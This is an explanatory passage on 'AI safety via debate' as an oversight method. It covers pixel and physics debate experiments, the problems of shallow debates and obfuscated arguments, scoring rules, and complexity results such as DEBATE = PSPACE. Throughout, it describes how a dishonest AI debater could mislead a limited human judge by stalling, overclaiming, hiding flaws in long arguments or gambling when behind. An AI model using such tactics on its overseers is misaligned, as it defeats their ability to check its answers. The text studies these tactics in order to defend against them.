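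The experiment leaves out language and human judges. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues asked whether it is still easier to tell the truth than to lie when the judge can't easily check the facts, and whether people can accurately judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The experiment can't settle either question, because a debater can't lie about a pixel or make it more appealing by describing it well.

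Irving and colleagues took a small step towards debate in natural language by having people debate whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything and draw rectangles to mark locations, but each could reveal only one pixel. An honest debater might say that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. The liar might reply that it is a blade of grass, and the honest debater could then point out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Eventually the disagreement narrows to a single pixel, which the judge can check.

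The honest debater usually won, but these were informal games. Irving and Askell also warn that a judge can make lying too hard for a person by asking both sides to name as many details as they can in 15 seconds. An AI system might easily invent details that quickly, so success against human liars may not carry over to AI debaters.

### Questions too deep for the debate

Even if every branch ends in something the judge can settle, the debate may have to stop before reaching that point. Stopping early can change the result, as it would if the holiday debate ended with the passport objection.

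Kovařík and Carey studied this problem with a mathematical model based on the digit game. The answer to a question depends on some facts about the world, and in each round each debater reveals one fact. The judge draws the correct conclusion from the facts revealed, but does not consider that the debaters chose them strategically. If there are at least as many rounds as relevant facts, optimal play gives the right answer, because either debater could reveal all of them alone. If the debate is even one round too short, the answer can be as wrong as possible.

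Sometimes the truth takes longer to prove. If a claim is true only when ten conditions all hold, the honest debater has to establish all ten, while the liar only has to avoid helping. In other cases the answer depends on the last fact. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of five light switches are on, and each is equally likely to be on or off. Knowing the positions of four doesn't help. If each debater can reveal only four facts, one of them can spend its turns on irrelevant facts, and the judge can then only guess.

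A liar can also stall by pointing out a genuine but unlikely problem, so that the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves it. If the liar can do this often enough, the debate ends before the judge hears the rest of the honest case.

Kovařík and Carey suggest treating it as a warning sign if the result changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order. The digit experiment showed some of this effect. With six pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest debater won 81.5 per cent of the time when the liar went first, but only 67.4 per cent when the honest debater did. With a committed liar, the gap was only three percentage points.

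Irving and colleagues try to prevent false verdicts on deep questions by letting a debater argue for ignorance. In a debate limited to 100 moves about who would win a long game, one debater can say that the game will take too long to resolve. The two then play it, with the opponent trying to win quickly and the first debater trying to hold out. If the opponent wins within 100 moves, the question was answerable; otherwise, the first debater has justified its claim. This lets the debaters settle whether 100 moves are enough even when they can't settle who would win.

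The debater must also show that the long branches matter. Professional games of Go very rarely last more than 400 moves, although researchers have constructed games lasting more than 10<sup>47</sup>. Such long games don't make ordinary positions unclear, because players have no reason to enter those branches. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, a player wants to keep a score to 4 or below, but can avoid a long branch only by accepting a score of 10. The other player can therefore force the game into the long branch, and pleading ignorance is justified.

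The problem is worse if arguments never run out. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater also has a defeater. But if every good argument also has a misleading reply, the last speaker always wins. Shah answers that the honest debater wins if the debate lasts long enough for arguments to run out, because the liar eventually has no convincing reply left.

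Shah argued that if the debaters never run out of replies, no way of scoring debates by the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing the debaters can observe separates honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski agreed, but thought training might still favour honesty if honest replies are easier to find. That would depend on how the debaters learn, which the argument from optimal play doesn't cover.

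### When a single path is evidence

Barnes told AXRP that winning a debate is evidence for an answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms. If the second debater had never heard of expedited passports, Alaska would have won because of that gap in the debater's knowledge, and the judge would have learned very little about Bali.

The debaters need to be strong as well as evenly matched. Two equally weak debaters may overlook the best arguments on both sides, so their answers will be less useful. Irving and Askell hope that such debates will at least not be malicious, because misleading the judge should still be a losing strategy between equals.

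Even in self-play, speaking first or second may be an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest measuring the advantage and correcting it if necessary. Developers could hold each debate twice, switching the order the second time, or have both debaters speak at once. They could also give one side a handicap, like the 6.5 extra points the second player receives in Go.

Another suggestion is to let each debater see the other's internal computations from earlier turns. This would make deliberate lies easy to discover, but the honest debater would still have to refute them in a way the judge could follow.

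No practical system will play optimally, so the argument also depends on nearly optimal play being good enough. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to equilibrium would not try to mislead, even if they sometimes missed an argument, but they admit that this is "far from a solid argument".

### Where the main objections apply

Joe Collman questions whether the judge will decide the question asked. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, he imagines a debate about what 2 + 2 is. One debater answers 4. The other ignores the question, describes a way to greatly reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues that rewarding this answer would be best for the world. A judge who cares most about consequences might agree. The system would then no longer be answering questions, though Collman doesn't claim that the result would be harmful.

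A commenter replied that the judge could act on the plan and still mark 4 as correct. Collman partly anticipates this reply, arguing that the judge might reward the plan to encourage useful information in future. Restricting debates to multiple-choice questions would largely remove the problem in practice, but would also rule out many useful answers. Collman's objection challenges the premise that the tree ends in claims the judge will settle, since a judge who can settle a claim may choose to reward something else.

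The objection that judges are biased challenges the same premise. If the judge would settle the final claim wrongly, backward induction carries the error up the tree, and optimal debaters will steer the debate towards that claim. The premise may also fail for questions that require weighing many considerations together, because settling the final claim on one path may not answer the question.

Obfuscated arguments, by contrast, cast doubt on the premise that debaters play optimally. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into parts that are too hard to solve. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a flaw, but the honest one can't find it. The game tree contains a winning reply, but no debater with realistic computing power can play it. The objection that training may not produce honest debaters challenges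 the same premise.

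## Weighing many considerations when a debate follows only one

An idealised judge would weigh everything that bears on a question, while a debate follows one line of argument. They can reach different conclusions when the answer depends on many small considerations, none of which is decisive.

Suppose the judge in the holiday example sees ten small advantages in Alaska, such as a cheaper flight and less jet lag, each worth one point. Bali's only advantage is its beaches, which are worth five points. Weighing everything, the judge would choose Alaska by ten points to five. But if each debater presents only their strongest argument, the judge compares a cheaper flight with better beaches and chooses Bali by five points to one.

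The Alaska debater can't easily recover, because the beaches really are better and it has no flaw to expose. It could bring up jet lag, but under the original rules a debater that switches arguments has admitted defeat. So the premise that the debater with the right answer always has a winning reply seems to fail.

### Challenging a summary

Irving and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2018. They suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence, and the other could challenge any part of the summary.

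In the holiday case, the Alaska debater would say that Alaska's advantages add up to ten points and Bali's to five. The Bali debater has to dispute one of these totals, so suppose it says that ten is too high. The Alaska debater then splits its ten reasons into two groups of five and gives each group five points. If ten is too high, at least one group's total must be too high, and the Bali debater picks that group. After at most four splits, the debaters are arguing about a single reason, such as whether less jet lag is worth a point. The judge can answer that, and otherwise only has to check that the totals add up. Here every reason is worth what the Alaska debater said, so Alaska wins.

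The method solves the problem when reasons are simply added together, and it lengthens the debate only modestly because each split halves the number of reasons in dispute. Irving and colleagues note, however, that even for a simple average over a large data set, the debate must get longer as the data set grows. The debaters must also be able to work out the total for any group and describe the groups in a way the judge understands.

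They doubt that the method works when considerations don't combine by a simple operation like addition. The beaches might be worth five points in dry weather and nothing in the rainy season. A judge at the end of a path then can't settle how much the beaches are worth, because the answer depends on the weather. Combining evidence correctly may also require probabilistic reasoning that the judge doesn't understand, and people often can't state the criteria they use to reach an overall judgement.

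*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI ran between people in 2019, using physics questions chosen partly because they require several strands of reasoning. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The dishonest debater often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. On the ice question, for example, a debater could truthfully say that the bubble takes up space and that the air escapes when the ice melts. This suggests that the level will fall, but it stays the same because the floating cube displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.

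An honest debater who may only dispute individual claims can't attack this argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano therefore added to each round the question of what the claims made so far imply about the answer. The honest debater can then dispute the step from the claims to the conclusion. This brings the weighing into the debate, but the judge still has to be able to tell good weighing from bad.

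### When the answer depends on parity

Partial evidence is least useful for a question like whether an odd or even number of light switches are on, because a judge with no idea about any switch learns nothing about the answer until they have seen them all. Kovařík and Carey also describe a version in which the judge is confident but often wrong. Suppose all the switches are on, but the judge expects almost all of them to be off. Each time a debater reveals another switch that is on, the judge assumes no others are on and becomes nearly certain of the opposite answer, so whoever speaks last wins.

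Summaries solve this problem too. One debater says whether the number of "on" switches is odd or even in each half of the row. If its answer for the whole row is wrong, it must be wrong about at least one half, and its opponent can pick that half. They keep halving the row this way until they disagree about one switch, which the judge inspects.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of such a debate a judge has to read. In one of its protocols, a debater writes out every step of a calculation, its opponent points to one step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. If the question is whether an odd or even number of a million switches are on, the paper's bound implies that the judge needs to read only about two dozen bits, most of which identify the disputed step.

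Parity is therefore hard only when debaters may reveal individual facts but not make claims about groups of them. Kovařík and Carey considered such high-level claims an especially promising addition to their model. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the wrong step. Parity also has an exact rule for combining two groups, while nobody has such a rule for deciding whether a set of considerations makes a policy fair.

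### When partial evidence is enough

Kovařík and Carey also identify questions on which a debate can get close to the truth before the debaters have revealed every fact, even without summaries. One kind involves independent evidence, such as questionnaire answers from people who haven't influenced each other. Each piece multiplies the odds of an answer by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard. The logarithms of these factors add up, so each debater should present its strongest evidence.

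The holiday example shows how this works if each point doubles the odds that its destination is the better choice. The judge starts at even odds, and each debater makes one point per round. After the first round, the Bali debater has nothing relevant left to say.

| Rounds | Points for Alaska | Points for Bali | Judge's probability that Alaska is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6% |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 20% |
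| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 97% |

The debate needs at least six rounds to favour Alaska. Kovařík and Carey show that a debate's error, in points, is the difference in total weight between the arguments the two sides have left unsaid. A short debate can therefore omit a great deal and still be accurate if the omissions roughly balance. The objection is most serious when one side has a few strong arguments and the other has many weak ones.

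If the debaters present their evidence from strongest to weakest, the judge can work out the most that the losing side could still gain, and can sometimes stop early. Here the judge could stop after six rounds, because by then Bali's evidence has run out and Alaska is ahead.

Kovařík and Carey prove another result for questions where a few facts matter much more than the rest. In their example, each fact can affect the answer only half as much as the one before, and each statement halves the range of possible values for one fact. Either debater can then keep the judge close to the truth by focusing on the most important facts. By the calculation in their proof, the error after 55 rounds is at most about 0.6 per cent of the range of possible answers.

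Both results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. For example, ten reasons to visit Alaska aren't independent evidence if they all come from the same brochure. The judge also may not know before a debate starts which facts matter most.

### Interested parties with checkable evidence

Economists had already studied a similar problem with lobbyists and lawyers in mind. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Milgrom and Roberts asked when competition between people trying to influence a decision reveals all the relevant information. In their model, these people can withhold information but can't lie. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) gives their definition of a verifiable message, which is a set of possibilities that must include the true one. For example, someone selling a car that has done 90,000 miles could give the exact figure or say "between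 50,000 and 100,000", but couldn't say "under 80,000".

A sophisticated buyer may not need sellers to compete. Such a buyer treats a vague answer as a sign of bad news and assumes the car has done 100,000 miles, so the seller does better to admit to 90,000. This works only if the buyer knows which facts matter and what the seller wants. A naive buyer might take the vague answer at face value and guess 75,000.

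Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally protect a naive or badly informed decision-maker. If a dealer and a mechanic both profit from the sale, neither has a reason to correct a buyer who overrates the car. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for scepticism and prior knowledge. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica say that full disclosure in these models requires at least one party to want the truth known, whatever it is. If a rival dealer loses when the buyer overrates the car, and the seller loses when the buyer underrates it, one of them has a reason to correct either mistake.

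Debate meets this condition by design when one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one. The game is zero-sum, so any mistake that helps one debater hurts the other. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model is naive in the economists' sense, ignoring that the debaters chose what to reveal. The paper's finding that a long enough debate gives the right answer therefore closely resembles Milgrom and Roberts's result.

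Debate fits the economists' other assumptions less well. They assume that the parties know the truth and can prove all of it in one message that the decision-maker can understand. In a debate, the honest side may know that the judge is mistaken but lack the time to show it. Debaters can also lie, so opposed interests help only if the opponent can expose the lie.

If nobody can check what the debaters say, their opposed interests may not help at all. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models competitive debate as messages that the debaters can send without penalty and the judge can't verify. In the worst equilibrium, the judge does no better than if it ignored both debaters. Debate's defenders therefore need arguments to end in something checkable, such as a genuine pixel or quotation.

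Heckett and Conitzer examine what a judge can do when the evidence is checkable but there is too much of it. They imagine a politician who asks two economists with opposite aims to each give four historical examples of what happened after the minimum wage rose. One economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which side has more.

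The politician can find out which economist has more examples by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. In Heckett and Conitzer's version, the politician randomly marks about 0.45 per cent of all possible sets of four examples and favours whoever submits a marked set. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from only 70, so the other will usually have no marked set. If both submit one, the politician picks the winner using a randomly filled table published in advance. With a suitable choice of marks and table, the politician picks the right economist more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

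This accuracy depends on each economist knowing what evidence the other has. The rule also measures how many examples each side has, not how much they matter. In the holiday case, a rule like this would favour Alaska's ten small advantages even if Bali's beaches were worth 50 points.

### Claims that are only probably true

Most evidence is uncertain, so debaters need to be able to state probabilities. Barnes and Christiano found that this creates a problem when debaters are rewarded only for winning. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent, and the liar says 99.99 per cent. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the liar wins 98 per cent of the time.

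Barnes and Christiano's solution is a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater its best expected score when it states the probability it actually believes. A standard example is the logarithmic rule, where each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| The claim is | How often | Honest debater's score | Liar's score | Liar's lead |
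|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 98% | −0.020 | −0.0001 | +0.020 |
| False | 2% | −3.91 | −9.21 | −5.30 |
| Average | | −0.098 | −0.184 | −0.086 |

Over a hundred such claims, the liar gains about 2 points on the 98 that are true and loses about 10.6 on the two that are false. The game can stay zero-sum if each debater's reward is its own score minus its opponent's.

Training must reward the average score for this to work, because the liar still does better on 98 of every 100 claims. Irving and colleagues had noticed a related problem with rewarding only wins. A Go player who is behind will start a risky fight, because a large loss counts the same as a small one, and a losing debater might lie for the same reason. Graded scores would discourage gambles that make the average result worse, but they require more information from the judge.

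They may also require more precision than a judge can provide. If nobody finds out whether the claim was true, the scores have to depend on how likely the judge thinks it is. A judge who thinks the claim is more than about 99.6 per cent likely would give the liar the better expected score. Barnes and Christiano found that, in some honest arguments about physics problems, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side. They thought requiring this much confidence was probably unreasonable.

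Probabilities can also mislead when claims depend on each other. Suppose the liar's case requires two claims to be true, and the honest debater knows that at least one is false but not which. If the honest debater gives each claim a 50 per cent chance, a judge who multiplies the two will conclude that the liar has a 25 per cent chance of being right. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters answer each question assuming that the opponent's earlier claims are true. The honest debater can then give the first claim a 50 per cent chance and the second no chance if the first is true.

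## What complexity theory proves about debate with a limited judge

Two debaters can lead a judge to the one light switch they disagree about by repeatedly halving a row of switches. Irving and colleagues proved a general result about how much debate can help a weak judge, using a computer program to represent the human judge. They used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

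### P, NP and PSPACE

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. For an input of length n = 100, an algorithm that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, far more than any computer could carry out. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

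For a problem in NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) compares this to a Sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but if someone supplies 300 names, a program can check them by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

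Sometimes even a proposed solution is hard to check. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether any smaller circuit does the same job as hers. If a colleague proposes one, she would have to compare the two circuits on every possible input. If they differ, a critic could show this by naming one input on which their outputs don't match. This problem is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level allows one more statement from one side or the other.

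PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is deciding who would win a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A program can try every continuation in turn, which would take an extremely long time. But it only has to store the continuation it is exploring and the best result so far at each move, and it can reuse that memory for the next continuation.

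Each of these classes contains the ones before it. Most computer scientists believe that the classes are all different, but nobody has proved even that P differs from NP. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, while Basu and Sabin quote another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, who feels that a proof is "not far". If P turned out to equal PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could answer every question in PSPACE without debaters.

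### From a judge alone to a full debate

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, which reads a question q and any statements about it and answers yes or no. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. The problems the judge can decide then depend on how many statements it reads.

| What the judge does | Formula | Class | Comparable training method |
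|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) | P | Learning from labelled examples |
| Checks one answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Hears an answer and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Second level of the hierarchy | Games of two moves |
| Hears a fixed number of statements, n | ∃x<sub>0</sub> ∀x<sub>1</sub> … H(q, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, …) | Level n of the hierarchy | Games of n moves |
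| Hears more statements for longer questions, up to a polynomial limit | The same pattern, continued | PSPACE | Games of varying length |

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". In the holiday example, the formula with one reply means that there exists a destination x such that, for all rival destinations y, the judge likes x at least as much as y. Theorists usually call the debaters Alice and Bob, so here Alice names x and Bob names y.

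A longer formula describes a longer debate. For example, ∃x<sub>0</sub> ∀x<sub>1</sub> ∃x<sub>2</sub> ∀x<sub>3</sub> H(q, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) means that Alice can say something such that, whatever Bob replies, she can say something such that, whatever he replies, the judge answers yes. If the formula is true, Alice can force a win. If it is false, Bob can force a win by choosing the right reply to each of Alice's statements.

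### Theorem 1

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

The short proof relies on a textbook result. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time program H and an alternating formula, with polynomially many statements, that is true exactly when the answer is yes. If H is the judge, Alice can force a win when the answer is yes, and Bob can force a win when it is no.

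Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch the idea behind the textbook result. A program with 100 bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>100</sup> states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If it finishes, it does so within that many steps, because otherwise it would return to an earlier state and loop forever. Suppose Alice claims that the program ends by answering yes. She says what its memory holds halfway through, and Bob picks the half of the run that he thinks is wrong. They repeat this on that half, and after 100 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check.

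Debates of this kind can't solve anything outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out the result of optimal play using only polynomial memory, by exploring the possible debates one at a time, as in the Go example. Irving and colleagues sum this up as "DEBATE = PSPACE".

In 1981, long before the debate proposal, Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published the main result. They showed that imaginary computers called alternating Turing machines can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve with polynomial memory. *Computational Complexity* (2006) explains such a machine as a game in which one player chooses the next step at some points and the other player chooses at the rest. The machine accepts an input if the first player has a winning strategy. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive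 Complexity Classes*, restate the 1981 result as a fact about two-player games in which both players see everything and the number of moves is polynomial.

In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied refereed games, which are closely related to debate. In these games, two sides send private messages to a judge who can ask random questions. The judge can settle every problem in PSPACE with a single round, and any problem that a computer could solve in exponential time with polynomially many rounds. Barnes and Christiano later extended Theorem 1 to a larger class, NEXP, by adding cross-examination. Irving and colleagues contributed the idea of training AI systems on such a game.

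### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. Suppose the range is only 0 to 63, which contains 18 primes, and Alice says there are 19. As with the light switches, she must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half whose figure is wrong. They repeat this until they reach a single number.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's figures for the two halves | True figures | Bob picks |
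|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so Bob wins. The judge had to check six additions and test one number, and never learned how many primes there are. Alice could have put the false prime somewhere else, but Bob would have picked the claims that led to it. If she had said 18 and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no false claim to pick.

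The debate's advantage over counting the primes directly grows quickly with the range. For numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup>, the debate takes 100 rounds and leaves the judge one number to test. Direct counting would take about 10<sup>15</sup> steps with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite.

The same method works for counting any collection whose members a computer can check one by one. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow recalls a theorem by Seinosuke Toda that reduces the whole polynomial hierarchy to counting problems. So a computer with the help of such counts could answer any question that a judge could settle after a fixed number of statements. Nobody knows whether computers can do all of this counting in polynomial time. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that settles an algebraic version of this question, but Fortnow explains that it doesn't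 settle the question for ordinary computers.

### Simulations and random steps

Halving also settles the outcome of a long simulation, such as a model of how the planets move. Alice states the planets' positions at each midpoint, and 30 rounds are enough to narrow a billion steps to one.

This fails if the steps are random. Suppose a simulation moves a share price up or down a penny on each coin toss, and Alice claims that the price rose 1,000 times in a row. The chance of this is about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>. But the price could have risen on any single toss, so Bob can't point to a wrong step.

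Irving and colleagues considered several remedies. If the question specifies the result of every toss in advance, nothing is random and the theorem applies. But the debaters would then have to predict what follows from one particular series of tosses, and Irving and colleagues doubt a practical system could learn to do this, especially in a chaotic environment. Bob could instead point out that the price has risen suspiciously often, but they don't expect every misleading simulation to have such a sign. He could also present another plausible run that leads to a different conclusion, but a dishonest Bob could do the same when the original run was reasonable.

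*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a better solution. Alice states the probability of each outcome before every step. Each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either debater picks at random, the result is random too, so Alice can't choose the outcomes that favour her. If she says the price has a 50 per cent chance of rising, it rises when the result is 0.5 or less. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks a stated probability is wrong, and the judge then tests it by taking repeated samples. The method saves the judge a lot of work only when small errors in the probabilities can't add up to a large change in the final answer.

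### A judge chosen to fit the problem

Theorem 1 guarantees that each problem has a suitable judge, which we are free to design. In the prime example, the judge can add and can test whether a number is prime. But in practice, the judge has to be a person the developers can hire. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by how capable the debaters are. Whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question.

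They give an example in which a person judges a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The dispute eventually comes down to four statements about functors. Both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies the fourth statement, that the free functor is therefore unique. Even without knowing what a functor is, the judge can see that this follows from the other three, so Bob wins. Alice can't switch to disputing an earlier statement, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

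Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that sounds logical but has a hidden flaw. The judge might also understand any three neighbouring statements in a debate but lose track of all hundred. In theory this doesn't matter, because a judge can check a debate piece by piece, just as a novice can check that each move in a game of Go is legal. But people may find it much harder to judge fairly when they can't follow the whole debate.

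The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes mistakes, whereas a person might think that 51 is prime. And it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest Alice can defend the number of primes below 2<sup>100</sup> only if she can work it out. A human judge also can't carry out every polynomial-time computation, since an algorithm that takes n<sup>10</sup> steps runs in polynomial time but needs 10<sup>20</sup> steps for an input of length 100.

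Finally, PSPACE contains only problems with an exact definition, such as whether a number is prime. Nobody has written down a rule that determines whether a contract is fair, or what a particular judge would conclude on reflection, so it isn't clear what it would mean for such questions to be in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". They don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE, but they take the theorem as a reason to hope that a weak judge need not limit strong systems. The theorem establishes that, for problems in PSPACE, a suitable argument tree exists and the side with the right answer always has a winning reply, but both are still assumptions when the question is what a judge would conclude on reflection.

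### Human judgement as an oracle

Later work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues models human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers questions in one step. This oracle answers any simple question with yes or no, and an algorithm can query it at any step that requires a human judgement.

The blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She plans to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so that step is a query to the oracle. The correct answer is the one the plan would produce if a person answered every such question.

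This brings the theory closer to the reflective verdict, because the target is now the result of as much human judgement as the question requires. The target still differs from that verdict because the oracle gives the answers people actually give, rather than those of an idealised judge whose biases have been pointed out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if some of the oracle's answers are wrong.

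In their simplest protocol, as in the debate about a million switches, Alice writes out every step and Bob disputes one. Alice predicts what a person would say about each study, and checking the disputed step takes at most one human answer. The developers would therefore need to collect at most one human judgement for a review that called for a thousand. The debaters' predictions take no human time because they draw on what the systems learned in training.

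If people disagree about a study, Alice predicts what share would call it flawed. If she says three-quarters and Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters. The number of people the judge must ask doesn't grow with the length of the plan, as long as the plan's conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in the predictions.

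The oracle model also gives a reason to use two debaters rather than one. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge who can ask random questions can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single powerful system, even if that system may lie. But the methods behind such results require an exact mathematical description of the problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the results fail in general when a computation can consult a black box. Two competing debaters still succeed, because the judge only has to put the disputed question to the black box.

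All this requires reasoning that people can judge step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* replies that human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, so by a common assumption in computer science, either can imitate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. The post concedes that even this could be far too slow. A system might answer a question quickly with a shortcut it learned in training, while a version of its reasoning that people could judge might be as long as the training data set.

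Li and colleagues show a limit on debate protocols that treat the judge as a black box, as they say all earlier theory of debate does. When a claim depends on many sub-claims, any such protocol needs a minimum number of human judgements, real or predicted, to find a flawed sub-claim. The more easily errors in the sub-claims could change the answer, the higher this minimum is. Their own protocol already comes close to the minimum, so further progress will require assumptions about how people judge.

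### How much the judge has to read

Reading can also be expensive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of a misplaced comma, so someone should check every passage of an AI-drafted contract. But developers can't pay lawyers to read every draft a system produces in training.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's burden by a problem's debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays well. The count includes bits of both the question and the debate. The debate can be any length.

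If the answer can depend on any of a million bits, the judge must read about 20 bits. Each bit the judge reads can send them to one of two places next, so reading 20 bits gives them only about a million places where they might look. If they read fewer, they could never reach some part of the question or notice a change there.

The most bits a judge needs to read depends on the size of the calculation. When Alice has written out every elementary operation, the judge reads only the location of the one Bob disputes and three more bits to check it. This comes to 23 bits for a calculation with a million operations and 43 for one with a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input requires only around 20 readings however complex the problem is, but by their bounds 20 is the minimum, and the number they can guarantee is enough rises slowly with the size of the calculation.

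Their main theorem combines this method with Theorem 1. In an ordinary debate about a problem in PSPACE, the judge has to run a polynomial-time program on everything the debaters said. Alice can also write out the program's run, and Bob can point to an error in it. The judge then needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the program takes 10<sup>18</sup> operations on a million-bit question, 63 bits are enough. The converse also holds, so the problems a judge can settle by reading this little are exactly those in PSPACE, provided that the PSPACE computation may also use a fixed set of notes for each question length.

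Reading at random barely reduces the number of bits a judge needs. A judge who can tolerate being wrong a third of the time must still read about 17 bits of a million-bit question. Researchers are also unlikely to show soon that everyday computing problems need many more bits than the minimum. Proving that one of them needs 26 bits for a million-bit question, and correspondingly more for longer ones, would also show that it requires larger circuits than anyone had proved necessary when Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote.

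These figures count the bits the judge reads, which may be a poor measure of human effort. A judge can check an elementary operation from three bits because its rule is fixed in advance, but three bits of a contract mean nothing without the surrounding text. The debaters also do much more work than the judge, since Alice must write down a trillion results so that the judge can read 43 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when some steps require a human opinion, and whether a judge could read so little in debates between real language models.

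## Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters, unlike those in the PSPACE theorem, can't find the flaw in every false argument. In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people to look for rules under which the honest side reliably wins. They found ways to stop several kinds of cheating, but had no fix for obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

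### Debates about physics

In the 2019 experiments, people who knew some physics stood in for the AI debaters, and one of them defended a wrong answer. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, counterintuitive problems that need little mathematics, such as the one about the melting ice cube. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong but that debaters could explain. They had trouble with a question about Slinky toys because videos showed what the toy does, but nobody on the team could convincingly explain why.

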